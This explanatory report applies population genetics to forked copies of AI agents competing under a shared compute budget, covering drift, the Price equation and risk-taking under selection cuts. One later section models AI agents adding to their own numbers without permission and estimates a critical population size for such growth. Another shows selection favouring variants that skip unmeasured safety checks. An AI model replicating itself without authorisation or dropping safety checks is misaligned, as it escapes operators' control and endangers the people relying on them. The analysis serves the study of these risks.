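# Selection among copies of one AI agent that share a compute budget

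## How agents are copied, scored and removed under a compute budget

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or runs out of time. Because a single attempt at a hard task often fails, operators run many copies of the same agent at once and keep the best result. *When, Which, and What to Fork* (Wang, Kassem and Barker, 2026) describes this practice as a growing load on the servers that run language models.

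Each running copy of the agent is an *instance*, with its own context (the text it has read and written so far) and its own share of computing power. An operator *forks* an instance by starting a new one from its state, and the new instance is also called a fork. An operator *prunes* an instance by stopping it and freeing its compute. People do both to get better answers for their money. But if instances differ and their forks inherit the differences, repeatedly forking the best scorers and pruning the worst will fill the population with the traits that made the best scorers score well, along with any other traits they happened to have, even if nobody intends this. Researchers in several fields have asked which traits such a process favours when resources are limited, mostly without AI agents in mind.

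### One round

Suppose an operator has enough compute to run twelve instances at a time. All twelve work on the same task, and a grading program gives each result a *score*. The operator prunes the four lowest-scoring instances and forks each of the four highest-scoring ones once. This brings the number back to twelve, and the next round begins.

The *compute budget* is the fixed amount of processing that all the instances share. A type's *copy count* is the number of its instances running at a given time. A *lineage* is an instance together with everything forked from it, directly or through its descendants. *Truncation selection*, a term from plant and animal breeding, is the rule of keeping everything above a cut-off rank and discarding the rest.

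Cai, Ziakas and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a severe version of this in *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), on research and engineering tasks that occupy an agent for hours or days. Four instances start from nothing, and each uses about 6 per cent of the total budget. The best scorer becomes the leader and the other three stop. The leader works alone until a third of the budget is gone. The program then forks it four ways, gives each fork another 6 per cent, keeps the best and prunes the rest. It does the same at two thirds. The compute used by the pruned forks counts against the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method averaged 0.78 over thirteen tasks, against 0.47 for one uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs for the same compute. These results are a reason to expect more forking and pruning.

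*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes operating-system support for starting a set of forks from one frozen state and keeping whichever commits its changes first. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the total number of model calls constant at every pruning rate and uses the calls saved by pruning for further runs. Forking without any contest is already routine. According to *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, the company turned it on by default in its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026, mainly to hand off side tasks.

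### The three conditions for natural selection

When does such a process amount to evolution by natural selection? The usual answer comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, whose summary Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

1. Individuals in the population differ (variation).
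2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

The population changes as long as all three conditions hold. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 passage in which Lewontin reworded the third condition to require that offspring resemble their parents in their traits. This wording is more useful for agents because an operator would want to monitor their traits.

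Lewontin's 1970 statement does not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can work through a copied text file as well as through DNA. It does not require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, and selection occurs if one divides faster than the other. Both strains keep growing, and only their shares change. Under a compute budget with twelve slots, however, each additional copy of one type displaces a copy of another, and a type can fall to zero.

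Forked agents meet the second condition because the operator imposes it every round, but they may not meet the other two. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model which copies its own weight file (the numbers it learned in training) makes a perfect copy, so it replicates but cannot evolve. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set out to meet all three conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their twenty instances ran on one model and differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task. When an instance went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful instance's prompt.

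### What a fork inherits

Selection depends on how two forks can differ and whether further forks inherit those differences. Inherited differences are called *heritable variation*.

Forks of one agent normally run on the same weights, so selection cannot act on the weights unless somebody trains or alters them separately. A fork of an agent with altered weights inherits them in full. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions OpenAI's roughly 10,000 simultaneous agents on one mathematical problem, and stresses that a fault in the common weights or machinery can affect every instance of a lineage at once.

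System prompts and tools take much less compute to vary, and a fork can copy them exactly. According to Anthropic's documentation, a fork in Claude Code receives its parent's system prompt, tools, model and message history, while an ordinary helper agent starts with a fresh context.

Designers differ on whether a fork inherits the rest of an agent's state, which consists of its conversation and its stored files. Wang and colleagues' forks inherit both, while Cai and colleagues' forks inherit only the files. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, forking a session in its developer kit copies the conversation but not the files, so one fork's edits are visible to every session working in the same directory. If an operator prunes that fork, its edits remain and the other lineages keep working with them. Such edits spread without any reproduction, and selection among the forks can't remove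 them.

Copies that inherit more from their parent also tend to vary less. Cai and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on eleven tasks. A plain run averaged 0.45, clearing the conversation without forking averaged 0.55, forking with the conversation intact averaged 0.57, and forking with the conversation cleared averaged 0.71. Their explanation is that a fork that keeps its parent's reasoning tends to return to its parent's idea.

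Changes can build up only if inheritance continues past the first copy. A fork in Claude Code can't fork again, and in Wang and colleagues' system only the first wave of instances can serve as parents, so both stop after one generation of forks. In Cai and colleagues' runs, the surviving files go through selection three times.

The remaining factor is sampling luck. A language model picks each next piece of text at random from weighted options, so two identical instances soon produce different text. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that identical agents often diverged within the first few per cent of the text. Setting the randomness control to zero didn't eliminate the divergence, because the serving software has small irregularities. A fork makes new random draws, so it doesn't inherit its parent's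 luck.

### Two rounds by hand

The same twelve slots now hold three types, A, B and C, which differ in their system prompts. Each type starts with four copies. The rule again prunes the bottom four copies and forks the top four once each.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores in round 1 | 90, 80, 70, 40 | 85, 60, 55, 50 | 65, 45, 30, 20 |
| Pruned / forked | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
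| **Copies after round 1** | **6** | **5** | **1** |
| Scores in round 2 | 95, 88, 84, 76, 64, 35 | 83, 70, 61, 53, 48 | 52 |
| Pruned / forked | 1 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| **Copies after round 2** | **8** | **4** | **0** |

Population genetics has general equations for how such shares change, but this small example already shows that a type's growth depends on its competitors as well as its own scores. Type B's average score was almost the same in both rounds (62.5, then 63), yet B grew in the first and shrank in the second. A score of 50 was enough to survive round 1, but the lowest survivor in round 2 scored 61 because type A had taken more of the slots and raised the cut-off. Type C's last instance was removed even though it scored higher than C's earlier average of 40.

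### Pruning exact copies selects luck

Now suppose that A, B and C are only labels. All twelve instances have the same weights, prompt and tools, and none has any stored memory to pass on. The same scores could still occur by chance and lead to the same copy counts of 8, 4 and 0, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from the counts alone. The agent would even appear to have improved, since the eight instances kept in round 1 average 69.4, while all twelve averaged 57.5. But the next round draws new scores, and if this agent typically scores 57.5, the expected average is still 57.5. If the types had differed by as much as their first-round averages, the new mix of six, five and one would average about 64.4. Only this second gain comes from *selection*, a change in the mix because some types leave more descendants than others. When the types are only labels, the change in the mix is *drift*,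 which is due to chance alone.

The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen found the same thing in beans. Seeds from one pure line differ in weight, partly because of where the pod sits on the plant. Johannsen bred from the heaviest and the lightest seeds for several generations, and the average weight didn't change. Drift can also reduce the number of lineages quickly. In a control condition of Pilgrim and colleagues, new instances replaced two randomly chosen ones out of twenty each round, and after 25 rounds only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages remained on average.

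How much luck affects an agent's score depends heavily on the number of tasks. On a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores from ten runs of an identical agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Luck matters far more on a single task. One of their agents solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once and 15.5 per cent every time. On the 37 per cent that it solved in some attempts but not all, a round among five exact copies would have produced winners and losers even though the copies had no differences that a fork could inherit.

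Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, divide the variance in scores between tasks by the total variance, which includes the variance between repeated attempts at the same task. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions of the GAIA benchmark, this ratio was 0.304, so about 70 per cent of the variance came from inconsistency between attempts. For the stronger GPT-5, it was 0.629. If the ratio is calculated with types of agent in place of tasks, it gives the share of the score differences that selection can act on, which is zero for exact copies.

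A fork can, however, inherit the benefits of its parent's luck. In a study by Cai and colleagues, eight identical agents finished the same task with scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and a good deal of further compute didn't close the gaps. Each agent had settled early on one approach and kept refining it. A fork that inherits the best agent's files also inherits its good start, which helps the operator on that task. A better packing program on disk doesn't make the agent more careful or more sparing with compute next time, though a stored note that later instances read as advice might.

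Even a full inheritance of conversation and files can carry little of the parent's success. Forks in Wang and colleagues' experiment solved their task 53 per cent of the time when the parent went on to solve it and 48 per cent when it didn't. (These forks branched off well before the parent had finished, which leaves room for new luck.)

### Score is not fitness

The score is what the operator measures. *Fitness* is the expected number of working descendants that an instance leaves, and it can change without a change in score. In the worked example, B's fitness fell while its score held steady, because fitness depended on B's competitors.

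The copying rule can also depend on something other than quality. If the first fork to commit wins, speed matters more than polish. Wang and colleagues copy from the saved state with the most completed steps and don't use a grade.

Hintze counts only "working" offspring, meaning those that can themselves reproduce. This restriction matters because copying can fail. In Hintze's experiment, a small model writes out from memory the program that will train its successor. Of twenty attempts in each of three generations, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and all the others contained a fatal error. An agent can therefore rank first and still have poor fitness if it leaves its files in a state no successor can use.

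### Who pays for the compute

"Limited compute" can mean an allowance for each instance or a pool that all of them share, and Wang and colleagues' system has both. Each instance may take at most 150 steps, including any steps a fork inherits, and an instance that finishes early doesn't pass its unused steps to others. The instances share the memory that holds their contexts. It had room for 563,712 tokens (word fragments), and a typical instance needed 17,894, so 26 could fit at a time with 15 per cent held in reserve. The team then deliberately overfilled the memory. With 64 of 128 attempts live at once, 24.7 per cent succeeded and the batch took about ten hours, while with 32 live, 49.2 per cent succeeded in about half the time.

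The effect of waste on selection depends on whether each instance has a fixed allowance of compute or draws on a shared pool. Under a fixed allowance, an instance that rambles uses up its own steps. In a shared pool, its long context also slows its rivals, and a ranking by score may not show this. The compute that a frugal instance saves may also go to a rival's forks. Scarce compute therefore favours frugal agents only if the compute they save goes to their own lineage.

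### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use mathematical theory to derive what a given pruning rule and budget will favour, but not to check whether real agents meet the theory's assumptions. Experiments with digital organisms, small self-copying programs that compete for processor time in systems such as Avida, can run for thousands of generations, but these programs are far simpler than a language model. Engineered searches copy and discard capable agents, though their designers choose the score and usually care more about getting a good final result than recording which traits spread.

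Multi-agent learning can show what happens when successful groups grow, though mostly in toy worlds. Reinforcement learning on a single model strengthens whatever its higher-scoring runs did. This resembles selection among runs, but it changes only one set of weights, so there are no competing lineages to count. Selection experiments on language-model agents come closest to selection among agent copies, but so far they have used small populations and few rounds. Observing deployed systems provides evidence from real use, but without a control group it is hard to tell whether a change came from selection, drift or an operator's deliberate choice.

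## Theory: how copy counts change, by merit and by chance

In the first round of the worked example, type A went from four of the twelve slots to six. Each of its copies left 1.5 descendants on average, if a surviving instance counts as its own descendant. The general rule behind this step is the *replicator equation*. In discrete form, with p for a type's share of the slots, w for its fitness and w̄ for the average fitness of all instances, it reads:

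new p = p × w / w̄

Population geneticists prefer to work with shares like this because a type with a constant number of offspring above one would otherwise grow forever (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026, *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*).

Suppose a type holds 1 per cent of the slots and leaves 10 per cent more descendants per copy than the rest. The ratio of its copies to all others starts at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The type reaches half the slots when the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes about 48 rounds (ln 99 / ln 1.1). Most of the growth comes late, and after ten rounds the type still holds only 2.6 per cent. With three rounds of selection, as in Cai and colleagues' runs, its share would grow from 1 to 1.3 per cent.

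### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows types. To follow the average of a trait, such as the number of tokens an instance uses, biologists turn to an equation that George Price published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone:

1. Give each parent instance a trait value z, and write E(z) for the average over all parents.
2. Let w be the factor by which the share of a parent's lineage grows in one round. Shares add up to one before and after, so the average of w is exactly one.
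3. Let the parent's descendants have the average trait value z + Δz, where Δz is whatever copying changed.
4. The new average is then E(wz) + E(wΔz).
5. Subtract the old average, E(z). Because w averages one, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), and this is the definition of the covariance of w and z.

The result is:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance, called the *selection term*, is positive when instances with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other part, the *transmission term*, covers systematic differences between parents and their copies.

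In the example, let z be a type's typical score, which is 70 for A, 62.5 for B and 40 for C. Their fitnesses in round 1 were 1.5, 1.25 and 0.25, so the selection term is 6.9 points. If the operator also rewords the prompt of each of the four new forks, and this lowers each fork's score by six points, the transmission term is −2 because the forks make up four of the twelve instances. The average then rises by 4.9 points instead of 6.9.

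The derivation doesn't require z to affect the score. If type A also happens to use the most tokens, token use covaries with fitness and average token use goes up. The derivation doesn't require organisms either. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the same two terms to learning algorithms.

Because the equation is true of any two populations, it cannot be used by itself to predict anything. Gardner reports that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals. Gardner accepts this limit, but defends the equation as a definition of selection that holds in every case.

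The selection term is often rewritten as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, and this form faces a sharper objection. In *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024), van Veelen takes two parents, one with a gene and two offspring, the other with neither. The slope is 2 and the equation balances, but two individuals are far too few to show that the gene had any effect. Gardner answers worries about the slope by arguing that slope times variance gives the right amount of selection however badly the straight line fits. That is correct for the round that has just happened. Van Veelen's warning matters more to an operator who wants to predict the next round, because with twelve instances a steep slope may be luck. Gardner's remedy for luck is to replace the realised number of offspring with expected fitness, but then somebody has to estimate it.

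### Fisher's theorem, and copies that differ from their parents

What happens if the trait is fitness itself? The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so with exact copying the Price equation becomes:

change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

This is a version of the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness rises until every remaining type is equally fit. In the example of the 10 per cent advantage, mean fitness rises by only 0.0001 per round when the better type holds 1 per cent of the slots, and by 0.0024 when it holds half.

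The theorem fails once copying introduces changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows this by restoring the transmission term. Suppose a hundred instances all run the best available prompt. The variance in fitness is zero, so selection cannot raise the average, and any careless rewording lowers it. In organisms, most mutations are harmful, and a population settles where selection and mutation balance. In Harris's more extreme case, each program in a chain designs exactly one successor, so there is never any competition, and fitness can follow any path, including a decline to zero.

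Copying errors can reverse which type wins. Suppose one type leaves 1.2 copies per instance, a fifth of them broken, and another leaves 1.1, a twentieth of them broken. The first leaves 0.96 working copies per instance and the second leaves 1.045, so the second takes over despite making fewer copies. For this reason, Harris judges a program by its "lineage exponent", the long-run growth of its line of descendants, rather than by its immediate fitness.

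A fixed number of slots causes another problem. The simple version of the theorem assumes that each type's fitness stays constant, but B's fell from 1.25 to 0.8 between the two rounds. Because there are twelve slots before and after each round, the average instance always leaves exactly one descendant, however good or bad the agents become. A rise in mean fitness is therefore meaningful only if fitness is measured against an outside standard, such as performance against a fixed set of rivals.

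### The breeder's equation

How much of a round's apparent gain do the forks keep? Plant and animal breeders have long had a formula for this:

R = h² × S

The *selection differential*, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the variance in the measured trait that offspring inherit. The *response*, R, is the gain in the next generation.

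Suppose agents' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. Heritable differences, such as prompts, account for 4 units of that variance and sampling luck for the other 96, so heritability (h²) is 0.04. The operator keeps the top 20 per cent, which average 1.4 standard deviations, or about 14 points, above the mean. Their forks keep only 4 per cent of that lead, about 0.56 points, because the other 13.4 points were luck. With exact copies, as with Johannsen's beans, h² and the response to selection are both zero.

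*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* notes that this formula and Fisher's theorem are both special cases of Price's equation. Under the operator's rule, a pruned instance has a fitness of 0 and a survivor has a fitness of 5, so the covariance of fitness with score equals the 14-point gap. Multiplying by h² gives the part of the gap due to heritable differences.

The heritable share can be larger for forks than for sexual species. Sexual species reliably pass on only part of their genetic variance, because mating breaks up favourable combinations of genes, as *Natural Selection*, a post on the blog Fruit of Preterition, explains. A fork can inherit a prompt, tools and a file of notes together, along with any benefit that depends on having all of them.

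An operator can also raise heritability by testing more. Averaging each instance's score over 24 similar tasks cuts the variance due to luck from 96 to 4, provided the luck is independent from task to task. Half of the variance is then heritable. The survivors score only 4 points above the average, but their forks keep 2 of those points, which is three and a half times the earlier response for 24 times the testing. The same amount of testing would cover 24 rounds of selection on one task each, but the gains would not keep adding up, because exact copying adds no new variation. The best of a hundred such instances starts only about 5 points above the average in heritable quality, and selection alone can't take the population past that.

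Selection on score also changes other heritable traits that are correlated with it. If the heritable parts of score and report length have a covariance of 6 (in points times lines), a 14-point selection differential lengthens the average report by 14 × 6/100, or 0.84 lines a round. That is more than the score gains in points, although nobody selected for long reports.

### Drift and common ancestry

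These equations all describe averages. In a population of a hundred instances, chance also affects copy counts considerably, and the usual way to study it is the *Wright-Fisher model*. The population has N slots, and in every round each slot's parent is drawn at random, with equal probability, from the N current instances. The new instances then replace the old ones.

On average no type gains or loses. But *Structural Drift* describes how random draws move each type's share up and down until it reaches either zero or the whole population and stays there. Reaching the whole population is called *fixation*. Among a hundred equal instances, each one's lineage has a 1 per cent chance of fixation.

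Tracing ancestry backwards gives the time this takes. Among N slots, two instances had the same parent with probability 1/N, so for a hundred slots their lines meet about 100 rounds back on average. When k separate lines remain, any of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs could meet next, so the average wait is 100 rounds divided by the number of pairs. Adding up the waits from a hundred lines down to one gives 198 rounds, including 100 for the last two lines to meet. The time varies a lot. *Genealogies in simple models of evolution* (Brunet and Derrida, 2012) shows one simulated population of a hundred in which it was 125 rounds.

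Pruning by a noisy score is faster. Forking and pruning closely resembles *sequential Monte Carlo*, a statistical method in which a program runs many simulations side by side, copies the ones that fit the data and drops the others. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) proves that, under fairly simple conditions, the family trees of these simulations have the same statistics as those of the Wright-Fisher model once time is rescaled appropriately. The rescaling depends on the probability that two random simulations share a parent. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) calculates that probability from the offspring counts, by dividing the number of sibling pairs by the number of possible pairs.

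Suppose an operator keeps the top fifth of a hundred equally good instances and turns each into five. The resulting 20 families contain 200 pairs of siblings out of 4,950 pairs in all, so two instances share a parent with probability 4 per cent instead of 1. On average, two instances share an ancestor about 25 rounds back, and the whole population descends from one ancestor after about 50 rounds. If that ancestor's prompt contained an odd instruction that remained unchanged through later copying, all hundred instances now carry it, although merit played no part in its spread. Founding lineages vanished from Pilgrim and colleagues' control runs by the same process.

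Heritable differences in quality further shorten the time back to a common ancestor. In Brunet and Derrida's model with selection, every individual produces offspring whose trait values scatter around its own, and only the N highest survive. One simulated population of a hundred had a common ancestor 10 generations back. Under selection, this time grows with the logarithm of N, so for large populations, going from 100 slots to 10,000 only about doubles it, whereas the same increase makes it a hundred times longer under chance alone. A larger fleet therefore does little to prevent all copies from descending from one early winner.

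### How often a better variant dies out

A new variant begins as a single instance, and at that stage it can easily die out by chance. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* gives the probability that it leaves no copies in the first round of a Wright-Fisher population as exp(−(1 + s)), where s is its advantage. With s = 0.1, this probability is about one in three.

The chance of lasting success comes from a formula in Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*. Kimura treated a variant's share as a quantity that selection pushes steadily upwards while drift jolts it at random, and solved for the probability that it reaches 100 per cent before it reaches zero. For organisms that carry one copy of each gene, which is the version that suits forks, the probability is:

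u = (1 − exp(−2Nsp)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

Here p is the starting share. A single instance among a hundred, with a 10 per cent advantage, has an 18 per cent chance of taking over and an 82 per cent chance of dying out. For a small advantage s in a large population, a single instance's chance of taking over is about 2s.

Uneven copying makes the odds worse. The rule of thumb becomes 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a wide class of models. The variance is about 1 in the Wright-Fisher model and 4 when a fifth of the instances leave five copies each and the others leave none. This particular copying rule falls outside the class covered by the proof, but Smith and colleagues give the same formula from a simpler argument about the variant's early growth. In Kimura's formula,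 a variance of 4 has the same effect as cutting N from 100 to an "effective" 25 while the starting share stays at 1 per cent.

| Variant's advantage | Chance of takeover, parents drawn at random | Chance of takeover, top fifth copied five times, mostly by luck |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | 18% | 5% |
| +1% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| none | 1% | 1% |
| −1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The right-hand column fits the breeder's example. With scores that spread by 10 points, a variant that is truly 0.7 points better makes the top fifth 22 per cent of the time instead of 20, which is a 10 per cent fitness advantage. A single instance of it fails the first cut 78 per cent of the time and eventually dies out about 95 per cent of the time. Slight differences have little effect, so a variant that is 1 per cent worse than the rest takes over almost as often as a neutral one. An operator who suspects that a variant is good can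 start it in ten slots instead of one, which raises its chance of survival from 5 per cent to 40.

### When the total can change

So far, exactly one new instance has replaced each pruned one. Smith and colleagues point out that if a model fixes N from outside, N stays the same even when every type is failing. This describes an operator who always refills the slots, but other operators buy more compute when the agents do well, or shut the whole project down.

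The simplest model of a changing total is *logistic growth*, in which a population of N instances grows by rN(1 − N/K) per round. It grows at nearly the full rate r while small and stops growing at the limit K, here the number of instances the budget can support. With r = 0.05 and K = 1,000, a population of 100 gains 4.5 instances per round, one of 500 gains 12.5, and one of 900 gains 4.5.

New variants do better while the total is growing, because fewer copies are cut. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* quotes a formula for this by Sarah Otto and Michael Whitlock. With the same r and K, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage has an 18 per cent chance of taking over if it appears when the population is at 100, and a 10 per cent chance if it appears at the limit. Variants that appear early in a fleet's expansion are therefore more likely to last. A variant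 that brings in compute itself gains even more. If a single instance of the variant in the one-in-three example caused the operator to double the slots from 100 to 200, the variant's chance of vanishing in the next round would fall to 11 per cent.

In logistic growth, each instance does best when there are few others, but individuals can also do better in larger groups. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now say a population has a *strong Allee effect* if it shrinks when below some critical size and grows when above it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask whether AI agents that increase their own numbers without permission could show this effect.

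Their population consists of N units, each an active AI system that can help to add further units. In every interval of length τ the population loses a fraction μ of its units. If each unit tries on its own to add others, succeeds with probability q and then adds κ units on average, the expected population follows:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

N multiplies gains and losses alike, so its size makes no difference to the direction. The population grows if q exceeds μ/κ and shrinks otherwise. If instead all units work on one joint attempt, and success adds κ units for every existing one, the equation becomes:

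τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The probability of success, p(N), now rises with the number of units. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. They assume that each further level of depth resolves a constant fraction of the cases still failing, that each level multiplies the work by a constant factor, and that the units' useful work adds up in proportion to N. The chance of failure then falls as N to the power −β, where β measures the gain from collaboration. The population breaks even at:

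critical N = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a population of known size N₀. In their example sixteen units succeed 10 per cent of the time, breaking even takes 20 per cent, and β is 0.035. The critical size is about 463. A laboratory that tested sixteen units would see a shrinking population, although 500 of the same units would grow.

The model also assumes that the mix of units stays the same, so it describes the population's size but not selection among types. It assumes that the fraction lost doesn't depend on N and that resources never run short. The last assumption can't hold under a fixed compute budget, where a population above the critical size would grow only until the slots were full.

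Other forms of collaboration change the result considerably. If useful work grows more slowly than the number of units, as N to the power 0.72, the critical size rises to 1,714. If a shared bottleneck makes the work level off, the critical size is about 550, but every population shrinks when β is below 0.026. If crowding makes large groups less productive than medium-sized ones, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

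There is little evidence on the value of β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to published results for groups of one, four and sixteen agents on a security benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the agents used. In their example, that range alone would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit uses three data points, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add to their own numbers. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits as a consistency check and say that the model doesn't establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

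The equation gives the expected population, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for all units at once, so the typical population can shrink even when the expected population stays constant. Suppose a tenth of the units drop out in each interval and a success adds half the number present at the start. At the break-even success rate of 20 per cent, five attempts typically bring one success and four failures. Together these multiply the population by 1.4 once and by 0.9 four times, which leaves it 8 per cent smaller. For the typical population to hold its size, the success rate has to be about 24 per cent, which takes roughly 1,900 units instead of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example.

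## Theory: which strategies a budget and a cut-off reward

The equations for copy counts use each type's fitness as a given input. Whether one agent is fitter than another depends on how the operator allocates compute, where the cut-off is set and which failures the copies share. If agents design their own successors, it also depends on how good those designs are.

### Success per unit of compute

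Suppose that each success earns a lineage a fixed grant of tokens for the next round.

1. A lineage that holds X tokens and uses t tokens per attempt can make X/t attempts.
2. If a fraction q of the attempts succeed, it has qX/t successes.
3. Each success earns g tokens, so the lineage starts the next round with X × g × q/t.

The grant g is the same for everyone, so a lineage's share of the budget grows in proportion to q/t, its successes per token. If a variant succeeds 10 per cent more often but uses 20 per cent more tokens, its budget relative to its rivals' is multiplied by 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, each round. A variant that starts with half the budget therefore holds about 30 per cent after ten rounds. If instead every instance has its own fixed allowance and each success earns one more slot, token use no longer affects growth. The same variant then grows by a factor of 1.1 each round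 relative to its rivals, and goes from half the slots to 72 per cent after ten rounds.

The third step, in which a lineage keeps what it saves, is essential, but an operator can easily undo it without noticing. Suppose the operator awards forks in proportion to successes, but runs as many instances as a common pool of 12 million tokens allows. If every instance uses 1 million tokens and succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the pool supports 12 instances and produces 6 successes. If every instance uses 1.2 million tokens and succeeds 55 per cent of the time, the pool supports 10 instances and produces 5.5 successes. The variant that uses more tokens still takes over, because each of its copies leaves 10 per cent more forks, while its extra tokens come from the pool that all lineages share. Selection therefore lowers the population's total from 6 successes to 5.5.

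A shared budget also affects how long an agent should keep trying. Suppose an agent needs 20,000 tokens to read a task, and every further 45,000 tokens of work halve the chance that its answer is wrong. The agent can't tell when its answer is right, so it always works for a preset length. A quick agent that stops after 45,000 tokens of work succeeds half the time, and a persistent one that works four times as long succeeds 94 per cent of the time. Under an allowance of 200,000 tokens each, the persistent agent wins. But the quick agent has 0.77 successes per 100,000 tokens and the persistent one only 0.47, so selection favours the quick agent when the tokens each lineage uses count against it.

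The same arithmetic applies to any work that doesn't affect the score. Suppose an agent spends 5 per cent of its tokens checking that its actions are safe, and the grading program doesn't measure this. A variant that skips the check gets about 5 per cent more successes from the same tokens. Starting with 1 per cent of the budget, it would hold half after about 90 rounds.

Two of the mathematical models of AI evolution measure fitness in compute. Harris defines a program's fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. A run that misses its time limit leaves no successor, so slow programs lose fitness even if nobody charges them for tokens. Lo and Zhao measure the population in fixed units of compute, each enough to run one copy of a reference model. A deployed model four times the size of the reference model counts as four units and has to bring in four times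 as much to hold its share.

### Risk-taking

Suppose two types use the same amount of compute and have the same average score, but one is more erratic. Both types' scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for the steady type and 2 for the erratic type. The population starts as an equal mix. The next table gives the share of erratic instances among the survivors under different cuts. The last column gives the difference in average score at which both types would survive equally often.

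| Instances kept | Erratic share of survivors | Break-even average of the erratic type |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 99.9% | 2.33 lower |
| Top 10% | 86% | 1.28 lower |
| Top 25% | 64% | 0.67 lower |
| Top 50% | 50% | equal |
| Top 90% | 46% | 1.28 higher |

The operator prunes every instance that misses the cut, whether it misses narrowly or fails completely. A high cut therefore favours an erratic type, because its very good results get it through and its very bad results do it no more harm than a near miss. When the operator prunes only the bottom 10 per cent, most instances pass comfortably and only a very bad result gets one pruned, so a steady type does better. This advantage is much smaller than the one an erratic type gets from a high cut. If the operator keeps only the top 10 per cent, the erratic type grows from half the population to about 99 per cent in two rounds.

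The last column should worry an operator more, because it means that a strict cut can favour an agent that is worse on average. More testing also helps here. Averaging each score over 24 independent tasks divides both standard deviations by about five, and the erratic type then loses ground under the 10 per cent rule if its average is more than 0.26 lower. But testing doesn't remove the preference for erratic agents when the averages are equal, because the erratic type is still twice as variable and still supplies 86 per cent of the survivors. All of this assumes that forks inherit the tendency to be erratic, for example through a prompt that encourages bold rewrites, but that each fork's luck is independent of its parent's.

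An extreme cut keeps only the best instance. Economists have long conjectured that contests like this, such as patent races, breed risk-takers, but Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that this is only partly true. In their main model, players from a very large population meet in random groups. Each player inherits a lottery from its parent and draws a score from it. The top scorer in each group leaves as many offspring as the group has members, and the others leave none.

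In pairwise contests, a safe strategy can beat a risky one with the same average score. Suppose the safe type always scores 1, while the risky type scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. The safe type wins two out of three mixed pairs and takes over the population, because the margin of victory doesn't count. In groups of five or more, the risky type wins more than its proportional share of contests in every possible mix, since only one of several risky players needs a high score. In groups of four, the number of instances that Cai and colleagues compared at each step, the population would settle at about 72 per cent risk-takers. Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that selection in large groups favours the strategy more likely to exceed any score above a certain level, regardless of how the strategies compare below it.

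They also analyse a single contest in which one winner is the parent of the entire next generation, and the result is weaker. Suppose a careful type scores 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a careless type scores 0 or 2. The careful type is never worse. In a large population, however, somebody almost always scores 2, and chance decides among those who do. If rare mutations keep reintroducing the type that lost, each type makes up nearly the whole population about half the time. The same would happen to an operator who always forks the single best instance on a test with a maximum score. Once the fleet is large enough that some instances reliably get perfect scores, selection no longer acts on how badly the other attempts fail.

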